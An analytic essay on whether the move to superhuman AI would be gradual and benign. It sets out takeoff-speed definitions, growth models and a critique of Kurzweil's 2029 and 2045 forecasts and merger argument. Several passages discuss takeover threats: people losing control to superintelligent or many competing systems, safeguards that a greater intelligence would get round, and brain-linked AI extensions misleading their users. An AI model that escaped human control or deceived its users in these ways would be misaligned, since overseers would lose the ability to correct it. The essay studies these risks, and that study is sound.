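# Whether the transition to superhuman AI could be gradual and benign: soft landings, takeoff speed and the case against a smooth singularity

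## What counts as a singularity, a takeoff and a soft landing

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which superhuman intelligence changes the world so fast, or so deeply, that earlier ways of predicting it fail. The idea centres on superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose books popularized the idea, expects a gradual and mostly happy transition, with machines reaching human level by 2029 and the singularity arriving by 2045. His critics doubt that the transition would be gradual, that it would be happy, or both. These are separate doubts, and much of the argument over the singularity goes wrong because people treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

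The reasoning behind the idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early, but that the machine would have to be "docile enough to tell us how" to keep it under control.

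Good's argument doesn't imply any particular speed. It gives a reason to expect each improvement to help produce the next, but if each is also harder to find than the last, a cleverer designer may only keep pace with the difficulty. The intelligence explosion could then take decades or stop altogether.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence could arrive by four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up along with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based his case for speed on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection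 works, whereas humans run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and Vinge wrote that "our models must be discarded" past that point.

Good's idea is a mechanism and Vinge's is a limit on foresight, and either can occur without the other. A self-improving technology might follow a predictable curve, and ordinary technical change might outrun everyone's forecasts without any superhuman mind. Vinge did not count the second case as a singularity. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s, apparently for ever-faster progress in general, but he thought that without superhuman intelligence such progress would yield only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

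### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and most of the dispute concerns how long it would take. Vinge (2005), in slides for a conference talk, described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with its exact beginning and end a matter of debate. He listed Kurzweil under "soft". A hard takeoff would happen in a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be hopeful about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. Some innocent experiment might set it off, or it might come as the climax of an arms race, and rational planning would probably have no effect on it.

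The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speeds differently in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely without excluding a slow one. He considered a takeoff complete only when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present humanity, according to the catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. The catalogue also gives the practical reason for separating these speeds. Over decades, governments can react and engineers can test slightly stronger systems one after another, but over days almost nobody can do anything. Sarma (2017) sets a third group of boundaries in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but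 concedes that no precise line exists.

| | Gradual | Intermediate | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Soft: years | None | Hard: perhaps under 100 hours |
| Bostrom | Slow: decades or centuries | Moderate: months or years | Fast: minutes, hours or days |
| Sarma | Soft: perhaps many months or years | None | Hard: minutes, hours or days |

A three-year transition is thus soft for Vinge but only moderate for Bostrom, and a six-month transition fits neither of Vinge's categories. It is more useful to call a transition "hard" if it takes hours to months and "soft" if it takes years or longer. People want a soft takeoff mainly because it would give them time to respond, and six months is rarely long enough for a legislature to pass a law and find out whether it works.

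"Soft takeoff" refers only to how long the transition takes. A soft landing is both gradual and good for people, so a soft takeoff may not lead to one. In his slides, Vinge favoured intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability with technology instead of building separate machine minds. He granted that it might not slow the transition at all, but thought it might let researchers keep up and exercise some control. He also reported an objection from a friend, Mike Gannis, that amplified humans would carry millions of years of bloody evolutionary baggage into their new powers, whereas machines designed from scratch might lack it. Vinge accepted this as a real danger. If Gannis is right, people could become superhuman slowly and by choice, and still do terrible things.

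### Speed, continuity, concentration and outcome

People often use "fast takeoff" as shorthand for distinct claims about how long the transition takes, whether it breaks with the earlier trend, whether it leaves one actor far ahead of all others, and how people fare in it.

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* takes its definition of a discontinuity from the researcher Katja Grace. A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict, and its size is the number of years the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain. If a score has risen ten points a year and then jumps fifty points overnight, that is a five-year discontinuity. Whether progress is continuous therefore depends partly on which past period the observer extrapolates from. Someone who projected eighteenth-century growth forward would have found the nineteenth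 century discontinuous, though few people living through it saw a single leap.

A transition can be both fast and continuous. One commenter on the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* imagines that developers reach superintelligence simply by training larger systems. In this example, the first economically transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34, about three times as many. If training runs kept growing at a steady rate, the two could arrive only a year apart, even though every system along the way would fall on the existing trend line.

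The post goes further and predicts that smooth takeoffs will, on average, take less calendar time than abrupt ones, because in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas in an abrupt one nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. This is only a plausible guess, but it shows why "slow" is a poor synonym for "continuous". The confusion stems from AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which is based on the order in which slower and faster doublings of world output occur, so a "slow" takeoff can still be very quick.

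People also mix in claims about causes. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems are improving AI, and many systems in many laboratories could contribute. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which one system repeatedly improves itself. Either process can slow down and stop. AI capabilities can also rise rapidly without either one. If plenty of computing power is already available when the right software appears, developers can scale up the software immediately just by spending money.

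The concentration of a takeoff can also vary independently of its speed. The economist Robin Hanson expects machine intelligence to make the economy double within months, but denies that one project would outgrow the rest of the world. Even if no single machine or company gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, people can still lose control to many competing systems if those systems run most of the economy and do not serve human ends.

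A long transition also does not guarantee that people will fare well, because time allows correction only if someone has both the means and the incentive to make it. Climate change is a precedent. Scientists made the first calculations of the greenhouse effect in 1896 and approached consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions have continued.

### Intelligence inside the machine and change outside it

Sarma argues in his note that takeoff speed is the rate at which AI systems' *level of intelligence* changes, and that people wrongly picture it as the rate at which the world around them changes. He concludes that a hard takeoff should disrupt society less than a soft one, provided the systems' designers have given them the right values and those values stay stable, because more intelligent systems act with more information and more skill.

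Sarma's distinction between the speed of a takeoff and its benefit holds up better than his conclusion. He says the practical value of a soft takeoff is that it gives people a chance to intervene when early systems turn out to have design flaws. His argument is therefore usable only by people who already know that the systems are sound, since everyone else still needs that chance. Even well-intentioned systems might judge that great and rapid upheaval was worth it. Still, a hard takeoff with a good outcome is at least possible, which is enough to establish that speed and benefit are logically separate.

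Little visible change in daily life is therefore weak evidence of a slow takeoff. AI capability could jump inside a laboratory while shops and hospitals ran much as before, and a measure based on economic output would show the jump late. The economy can also change suddenly when many firms at once adopt a technology that has been improving steadily for years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to interpret as a forecast of how long the technology would take to spread through firms and institutions.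 The wording of such questions can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, and the survey predates the systems of the last three years. Still, the respondents plainly did not expect jobs to disappear as soon as machines could do them.

### Exponential growth and faster-than-exponential growth

Whether progress accelerates gently or explodes comes down, in the simplest model, to one exponent:

dA/dt = kA^p

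Here A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. When p equals 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest at a fixed rate, and every doubling takes the same time. When p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the model, A then becomes infinite on a definite date. When p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

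Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With p = 1, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take ten years. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so ten doublings take slightly less than two years and the curve diverges at two years. With p = 1.1, ten doublings take about seven and a half years and the curve diverges after about fifteen. So a takeoff can be soft, at least for much of the way, even with an exponent above 1. The pace also depends on k and the starting point.

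Bostrom's formula indicates where the exponent comes from. He set the rate of change in intelligence equal to "optimization power", the effort going into improvement, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. If effort rises in proportion to capability and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential (p = 1). Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough to get p above 1; effort must grow faster than capability, or the problems must become easier. Bostrom expected difficulty to fall and effort to climb steeply after "crossover", the point at which a system contributes most of the work on its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6* doubts this, and identifies as most controversial the assumption that either crossover lies close to human level or growth before it is already explosive.

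No real process reaches the infinity in the equation. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a law of this type to the history of world population and concluded that, if the pattern held, the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the fit used twenty-four estimates spanning nearly two millennia, with an exponent of about 2, and that population was still ahead of the prediction as late as 1994. Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the outcome. In October 2026, a month before the date, there are a little over eight billion people, and growth has been slowing for decades, mainly because families have fewer children.

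Growth in machine capability would meet limits of its own. Energy, chips and time for experiments are all finite, and k and p stay constant only while these inputs keep up. In his 1993 essay, Vinge described how the singularity might not happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for increasingly complex hardware, and the performance curves would level off. An equation that diverges on a given date must stop being true by that date at the latest. Vinge's 2005 slides allow for this by describing a singularity as a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". But a limit is little reassurance unless we know how high it is. The curve with p = 2 could break after ten doublings, and capability would still have grown a thousandfold in under two years.

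## Kurzweil's case for a gradual and benign transition

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave what is probably the most detailed defence of a soft landing. His argument about speed has four steps:

1. Information technologies improve exponentially, because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next.
2. If the trend continues, a computer will pass the Turing test in about 2029. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which.
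3. A machine that has only just passed is not yet a good enough engineer to set off an intelligence explosion. An "era of consolidation" follows, in which machine intelligence makes rapid gains without running away.
4. Only in the mid-2040s will there be enough computing power to multiply human intelligence about a billionfold, and Kurzweil reserves the word "singularity" for that expansion.

Kurzweil argues separately that the outcome will be good because people will merge with the machines, defences will improve along with the dangers, and each new technology will have to win acceptance in the market.

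Kurzweil recognizes that machines might improve themselves or become dangerous, though he is often caricatured as overlooking both possibilities. In the section starting on page 259, on "strong AI", his term for AI that exceeds human intelligence, he describes an intelligence explosion like Good's, with each round of improvement faster than the last. He calls the logic of this runaway "valid" and disputes only its timing. Just before, he writes that "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled", so he needs a reason other than control to expect a good outcome.

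### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes a law of accelerating returns, under which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His favourite evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second a dollar has bought since 1939, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase, the points fall close to a straight line, from electromechanical relays through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil therefore treats Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, as one episode in a longer trend, and he expects another technology to take over when transistors reach their limits. In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his talks, he put the total increase in computation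 per dollar since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold.

However, the chart tracks the price of calculation, which is not a measure of intelligence. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, pieces together how Kurzweil gets from hardware to software. He grants that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He says that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, that data about the brain doubles about as fast, and that working models follow soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never converts this progress into years or compares it with the pace of hardware, so it is unclear why the software should be ready on time.

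In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) expected researchers to take about twenty years to work out the principles behind the brain's several hundred regions. He thought this feasible because the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he estimated would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

Those twenty years have now passed. Engineers have built their most capable systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without first finding out how each region of the brain works. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI has still held up well. In the sequel he notes that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched it in May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". But if human-level AI does arrive on time, that will support his date more than his reasoning, because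 it will have come by a route he did not expect to matter most. He can fairly reply that nobody could have trained these networks without the cheap computation his chart predicted.

The writer Kevin Kelly had objected that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and so has no special point to call a singularity. Kurzweil agreed that the growth is smooth and that the singularity is "not a discrete event", but he called the growth explosive once it reaches a certain scale. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it doubled from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far greater.

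Abilities may also arrive unevenly even if the price of computing falls smoothly. Kurzweil recounts that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, judged that machines able to describe the content of an image were at least two decades away. Google presented one the following month. Kurzweil tells the story to show that experts underestimate progress, and he adds that breakthroughs seem to come suddenly and with little warning. This counts against the hope that a soft takeoff will give people time to see each new ability coming.

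### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil bases the later date on hardware, in the section of *The Singularity Is Near* that starts on page 127. He assumes that 10^16 calculations per second are enough to reproduce what one human brain does, which he regards as conservative because it is the top of a range of estimates that starts at 10^14. Ten billion brains then come to 10^26 calculations per second. He compares this total with the world's annual production of computing power if it spends a trillion dollars a year on computation.

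| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| New computing power per year (calculations per second) | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| All human brains together | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| New machines compared with all brains | About equal | A billion times |

Kurzweil places the singularity in 2045, when he expects intelligence to have expanded a billionfold. He rejects the early 2030s, when the two quantities are equal, because he does not think the expansion would be profound by then.

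AI Impacts finds several gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He counts the hardware produced in a year when he means to compare total capacities, though the difference is small if computers last only a few years. He also infers from particular strengths of machines, such as accurate memory, that they will be better overall. The most serious gap is his choice of threshold. A billion times all human intelligence might mark the latest possible date for a great disruption, but it is unclear why nothing comparable would happen sooner. This is even harder to explain at the upper end of Kurzweil's own range. He thinks $1,000 might buy 10^20 calculations per second in the early 2030s, using specialized chips and spare capacity borrowed over the internet. The world would then be adding a thousand times the capacity of all human brains every year, more than a decade before his singularity.

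The figures also require the trend to speed up a great deal. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. In 2005 Kurzweil believed that price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, was doubling every year and that the doubling time was getting shorter. He called this "double-exponential" growth. Its doubling times shrink, as they do in the equation with an exponent above 1, but never fast enough for the curve to become infinite on a particular date.

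The acceleration has not appeared since. In the sequel, Kurzweil puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He also reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, which implies the same rate. In the October 2024 interview in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said a new Nvidia chip performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. If the doubling time stays at sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second in about 2034, only slightly later than he predicted, but it will not buy 10^26 until about 2074.

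Better software could make up the difference, and Kurzweil now multiplies hardware gains by software gains when he describes progress. But then the 2045 date depends on how fast software improves, and his chart of hardware prices is no evidence of that. He has also lowered the target, which in the sequel is an expansion of "many millions-fold". He expects this expansion to begin when people connect their brains to computers during the 2030s, with the machine part supplying thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. About ten more doublings by 2045 would add another factor of a thousand, which gives millions. This more modest forecast fits the observed trend much better. But the date stayed the same while the pace and the target both changed, which suggests that 2045 was never as firm a result as the calculation made it look.

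Slower hardware growth supports the case for a gradual transition only if hardware is what limits AI progress. If a moderate amount of computing power were enough for machines to take over designing better machines, hardware growth would no longer determine the timing of the transition.

### A hundred people from a shopping mall

Kurzweil answers this worry with a thought experiment. He points out that human-level intelligence does not by itself lead to runaway improvement, since the world already contained about six billion examples of it in 2005. A hundred people taken from a shopping mall and asked to improve human intelligence would not get very far, even with the full design, and would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Making them think faster or remember more would not immediately help. But a hundred scientists and engineers with the right backgrounds could improve a design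 they had access to. If machines matched a hundred such people, then a thousand, then a million, all working much faster than humans, progress would accelerate rapidly.

Kurzweil argues that a machine that passes the Turing test is more like the shoppers. It can match an average educated person, but it still needs time to acquire all the skills and knowledge that research requires, which is why he expects an era of consolidation.

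The argument shows that "human level" is too vague to mark the start of an explosion, but not that consolidation takes sixteen years. That would require an estimate of how long a machine with an average person's abilities would take to become an engineer, and Kurzweil gives none. He moves straight from the Turing test in 2029 to the mid-2040s, a date he took from the hardware calculation, which is unrelated to learning engineering.

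Kurzweil's timetable would be roughly right if a machine took as long as a person to become a capable research engineer, which might be ten years of study and practice. But in the same section he lists reasons why a machine would learn faster. Machines can share what they have learned directly, whereas people have to teach one another through language, which is slow. Once one machine had learned to be an engineer, every copy would be one too. Machines can also read everything on the web, work at peak performance all the time, and combine the best human skills from many fields.

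Hardware would not cause much delay either. If an engineer's mind needs 10^16 calculations per second, $1,000 buys enough hardware for ten engineers at the 2005 book's projected prices for the early 2030s, and $100 million buys enough for a million. On the slower trend since 2005, hardware for a million would cost about $1.5 billion in 2029, which a large company could still afford. The sequel cites a 2019 count of about 22,400 people worldwide who published original AI research. Adding a hundred engineers would hardly change the pace of a field that size, which supports Kurzweil's case, but a million would outnumber those researchers by more than forty to one.

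Kurzweil's later remarks further weaken the comparison with shoppers, because they imply that AI could do the work of many engineers before it could pass for a shopper. In the sequel he says that a machine will have to hide many of its abilities to pass the Turing test, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away. A machine at that level will therefore already far exceed the best humans "in most fields". He adds that the version of the test he agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor is much harder than others. In the October 2024 interview in *Ray Kurzweil* he explained that human level in 2029 means matching or beating whatever any human can do, and he expected language models to reach the standard of professional programmers "pretty soon".

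At most, the thought experiment shows that uneven abilities could slow the transition. A system might write excellent code but be poor at choosing which experiments to run, and one missing skill could hold up the whole cycle of improvement. Such a gap could plausibly last months or years, but the thought experiment gives no reason to expect it to last until the mid-2040s.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who was interviewing Kurzweil, asked why the singularity would wait until 2045 if human-level AI arrives in 2029. Kurzweil answered that machines in the 2030s would do remarkable things beyond human ability, but that he reserves "singularity" for the point when people, merged with AI, become a million times more intelligent. This explains the date by changing what it measures. The sixteen years now run from human-level machines to vastly enhanced people, so the takeoff in the usual sense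 could be over well before 2045, and the sequel expects "self-improving AI" in the 2030s. When Diamandis asked whether there would be an intelligence explosion with a hard takeoff, Kurzweil said no, growth would be exponential, though he allowed that this would look similar.

### Merger as a safety argument

On page 420 of the 2005 book, under the heading "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI", Kurzweil discusses machines hostile to people. He cites the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody can call back a self-improving AI, so its designers must get it right the first time. (Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that Kurzweil leaves out the feedback from smarter machines.) Kurzweil does not dispute the point. He replies that there will be "no absolute protection against strong AI", and puts his hope in how closely people and machines will be bound together. He argues that AI is coming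 from many separate efforts and will run throughout civilization's infrastructure and eventually inside human bodies and brains, and so "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

If this works, it would remove the conflict that makes superintelligence frightening, because there would be no separate machine population with its own interests and people would gain the same powers as the machines. In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, an early 2024 interview with the venture-capital firm, Kurzweil complained that people treat AI as though it came from another planet, when humans make it and base it on human thought.

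The order of events matters here, and Kurzweil has reversed it. In 2005 he expected full molecular nanotechnology in about 2025, a few years before strong AI, and wrote that people would have software running in their bodies and brains during the 2020s. The merger would therefore have begun before the dangerous machines appeared. He now puts human-level AI first. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026, he predicted such AI by 2029 at the latest, according to a South Korean newspaper report, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026). The fusion of brains with AI would follow in the early 2030s, and AI would enter the brain without surgery only in the mid to late 2030s. On this timetable, people would spend at least a year or two, and perhaps most of a decade, alongside machines that match or exceed them before the merger could offer any protection.

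Kurzweil's case also depends heavily on the idea that people who merge with AI would still be "us". Once the biological part supplies a thousandth of a mind's capacity, and later a millionth, it is unclear why its values would go on steering the rest. Kurzweil answers that a person keeps a core pattern that changes only gradually. That may be enough for personal identity, but it does not obviously guarantee decent behaviour. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, also in *Ray Kurzweil*, he predicted that people would no longer know whether a thought came from their biological brain or from its AI extension. He meant this as an attraction, but it would also make it difficult for people to notice that the extension had begun to mislead them.

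Diamandis said that when he asks audiences whether they would connect their brains to the cloud, about 20 per cent say yes, and he raised the possibility of humanity splitting into two species. Kurzweil compared the reluctance to early doubts about carrying a mobile phone, which almost everyone now does. He may be right about demand, but refusing a phone is only inconvenient, while people who refused a millionfold increase in intelligence would depend entirely on the goodwill of those who accepted. Merging would not create that goodwill, and Gannis's worry about the evolutionary baggage of amplified humans fully applies here.

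In the programme of defences that starts on page 422 of his 2005 book, Kurzweil recommends fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for diversity in society today, so that future machine intelligence will take on these values. He concedes that this is vague and "certainly not foolproof".

### Defences, markets and limited bans

Kurzweil's best evidence that defences can keep up with dangers is the history of computer viruses. When self-replicating programs first appeared, many people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Defenders responded to each new kind as it appeared, and Kurzweil judges that the remaining damage is a small fraction of the benefit people get from computers (in the section on relinquishment that starts on page 410). He stresses that this happened in an industry with almost no regulation. Biotechnology worries him more because defenders have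 to go through slow approval procedures that attackers can ignore.

Kurzweil anticipates the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He thinks this strengthens his case, because most virus writers would not release something lethal and society would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to the average attack. If a single release could kill millions, the restraint of most potential attackers would offer little protection.

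Computer security also depends on recovery. A virus infects some machines, a company studies it, and everyone else installs the fix. This would be useless against a threat Kurzweil describes, in which self-replicating nanorobots spread invisibly through the world's living matter, perhaps replacing one carbon atom in every 10^15, and then multiply everywhere at once. The destructive phase might take ninety minutes, with most of the damage in the last few. He concludes that a system of defensive nanorobots would have to be in place beforehand. He also admits that someone might hack it, and compares the result to an autoimmune disease. The history of antivirus software does not support this scheme, because antivirus developers could learn from attacks that did limited harm.

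Kurzweil does not extend the virus argument to superintelligence. After listing his defences against engineered diseases and nanorobots, he writes that they "will be inadequate" against hostile strong AI, because a greater intelligence will always get round measures devised by a lesser one. In an imagined conversation that closes the chapter, he suggests that strong AI will at least help people defend themselves against malevolent nanotechnology. A character named Ned Ludd adds that this assumes the AI is on our side, and Kurzweil agrees.

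On page 420, Kurzweil argues that open market competition, in which every step has to win acceptance from buyers, is the best way to get technology that embodies widely shared human values. He expects secret government programmes and underground development to produce something worse. The argument has some merit, because buyers do reject products that fail them, and a company that sells to millions of people has to care what they want. But buyers judge what they can see and what affects them, so they may be happy with a system that harms other people, or that has a flaw nobody will discover until it is much more capable. The argument also requires each step to be small, with enough time before the next for people to learn from it. If Kurzweil is wrong about speed, much of his case for safety fails too.

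Kurzweil also opposes what he calls broad relinquishment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that people give up whole lines of research. He objects that this would sacrifice cures for disease and relief from poverty, drive the work underground, and stop responsible researchers from developing defences. He accepts narrow relinquishment, such as a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own replication codes, so that machines would have to fetch the codes from a secure server. He also allows that well-defined temporary moratoriums may sometimes be necessary. His model is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when biologists suspended some experiments for ten months and then agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. He wrote in 2005 that the field had followed the guidelines strictly and had reported no accidents in thirty years.

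These proposals are sensible for dangers that people can identify in advance and contain. They are the tools Kurzweil trusts most, but he doubts they would contain an intelligent system, the danger he considers greatest, because such a system would by definition be clever enough to overcome them.

### What has changed since 2005

Kurzweil has not changed his dates. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news article published by ma.hu in September 2026, reports that he still expects human-level AI in about 2029 and a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045. In Barcelona in 2025, he called even the 2045 date conservative. Other people's forecasts have changed. When he first published the 2029 forecast in 1999, Stanford held a conference in response, and he recalls that most of the experts there thought human-level AI would take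 a hundred years.

Kurzweil has become more explicit about what is at stake in AI safety and more relaxed about the outcome. He warns in the introduction to the sequel that if humanity fails to meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, "our very survival is in question". He mentions devastating pandemics and chain reactions of self-replicating machines among the possible catastrophes, and calls for careful planning. But he expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the transition happens, and concludes that they are "ultimately not in competition with AI". 이 reported that at HumanX in 2026 Kurzweil conceded that AI might cause unemployment, but predicted that the benefits would outweigh the harms and that defences against misuse would grow more sophisticated.

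The interviewer in Barcelona asked Kurzweil whether people would lose control of AI systems. Kurzweil had just said that he was "not totally optimistic" and that powerful states might use AI to control their populations. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, he answered that information was becoming more positive, that people had overcome their earlier concerns, and that better methods arrive along with new problems. He had earlier pointed out that language models make things up less often than they used to, but a system can be accurate about the world and still pursue aims its makers did not intend. Twenty years before the interview, he had treated control as a harder problem and said that no purely technical strategy would solve it.

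## The objection that Kurzweil leaves out feedback from smarter machines

In June 2002 Kurzweil and Vinge took questions in an online chat on SCIFI.COM. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sent in two of the questions, and within days he posted a long complaint about Kurzweil to a mailing list. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that what Kurzweil calls the singularity is only the ordinary progress of technology. As he describes Kurzweil's view, industry makes better products every year, and some of them eventually think better than people, but these smarter products do not change the pace of progress.

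Yudkowsky drew this conclusion from two remarks. In the first, by Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the singularity would not start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. The transcript, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), supports the substance of this but not the wording. Kurzweil expected machines to pass the Turing test and soar past human intelligence by 2029, and he expected technology to appear to tear that fabric "by around the mid 2040s". The year 2040 comes from Yudkowsky's own question and understates the gap. Kurzweil explained the gap by saying that these machines would have to multiply, develop into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology, which would "take a bit longer".

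The only source for the second remark is Yudkowsky, who was an opponent of Kurzweil's. He had asked Kurzweil at a Foresight gathering why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil reportedly answered that this was "another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course". He did say something similar in the chat transcript, where he called strong AI "merely" the means by which technology will continue to grow exponentially.

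The objection is too strong if applied to the book Kurzweil published three years later, which describes this runaway feedback and accepts the reasoning behind it. But he derives his 2045 date from the projected price of hardware, and that calculation is the same whether people or machines do the research. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argued more generally that extending Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI to forecast 2099 contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress would become much faster once such AI exists.

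Yudkowsky also complained in 2002 that Kurzweil left no room for anyone to influence the outcome. If an action would make a good singularity more likely, the singularity might go badly without it, and Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil heard every such suggestion as an attack on his prediction. The complaint is unfair to Kurzweil's 2005 book, which sets out a whole programme of defences, but it fits the chat rather well. Yudkowsky also asked what the guests would say to the first team building a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted that there would be a clear threshold, then suggested "Respect your elders".

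### What happens when the researchers speed up

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, traces the simplest model of the missing feedback to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on faster computers, that they run on the computers they design, and that each doubling of speed takes them two years of their own time. The first doubling takes 24 calendar months. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so their next two years of work take 12 months, and the following doublings take 6 and 3. The doublings continue without end, but together they take only 48 months. If the process started in 2029, computer speed in this model would become infinite in 2033.

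One doubling a year from 2029 to 2045 would add up to sixteen doublings and improve computers about 65,000-fold. Solomonoff's researchers would finish the same sixteen in just under four years, with the last taking about half an hour.

The model leaves out the time that physical work takes. A fast enough thinker might do two years of thinking in half an hour, but nobody can build and test a new chip in that time. Suppose instead that part of each two-year cycle is physical work that greater intelligence can't speed up, and only the rest shrinks as the researchers get faster.

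| Months per doubling | Nothing fixed | 6 months fixed | 12 months fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Third | 6 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8.25 | 13.5 |
| Later intervals approach | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Time for sixteen doublings | Just under 4 years | 11 years | 18 years |

If each cycle includes a step of fixed length, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into an ordinary exponential, at a pace that depends on the physical work. The table's range covers Kurzweil's timetable, since sixteen doublings take sixteen years if a little over ten months of each cycle cannot be shortened. A gap of sixteen years between superhuman AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045 is therefore not absurd, but it requires a large bottleneck, and Kurzweil never argued for one.

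Yudkowsky considered bottlenecks in a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He imagined chip development stalling for ten years while human engineers looked for a breakthrough. If the engineers ran as software at 64 times human speed, the same ten years of work would take about eight weeks. But he granted that if robots and sensors were the limiting resource, progress would depend on how fast those improved. The disagreement is therefore about how much of their time researchers spend thinking rather than waiting for equipment.

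A fixed step also slows growth less than the table suggests if the gain per round increases. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that when every round of the feedback loop takes some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow faster than any exponential. If one six-month round doubled capability and the next three multiplied it by 4, 16 and 256, the total gain after two years would be about 33,000-fold. A bottleneck keeps growth gradual only if it takes up much of the cycle and each round brings a modest improvement.

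### Are better tools already in the curve?

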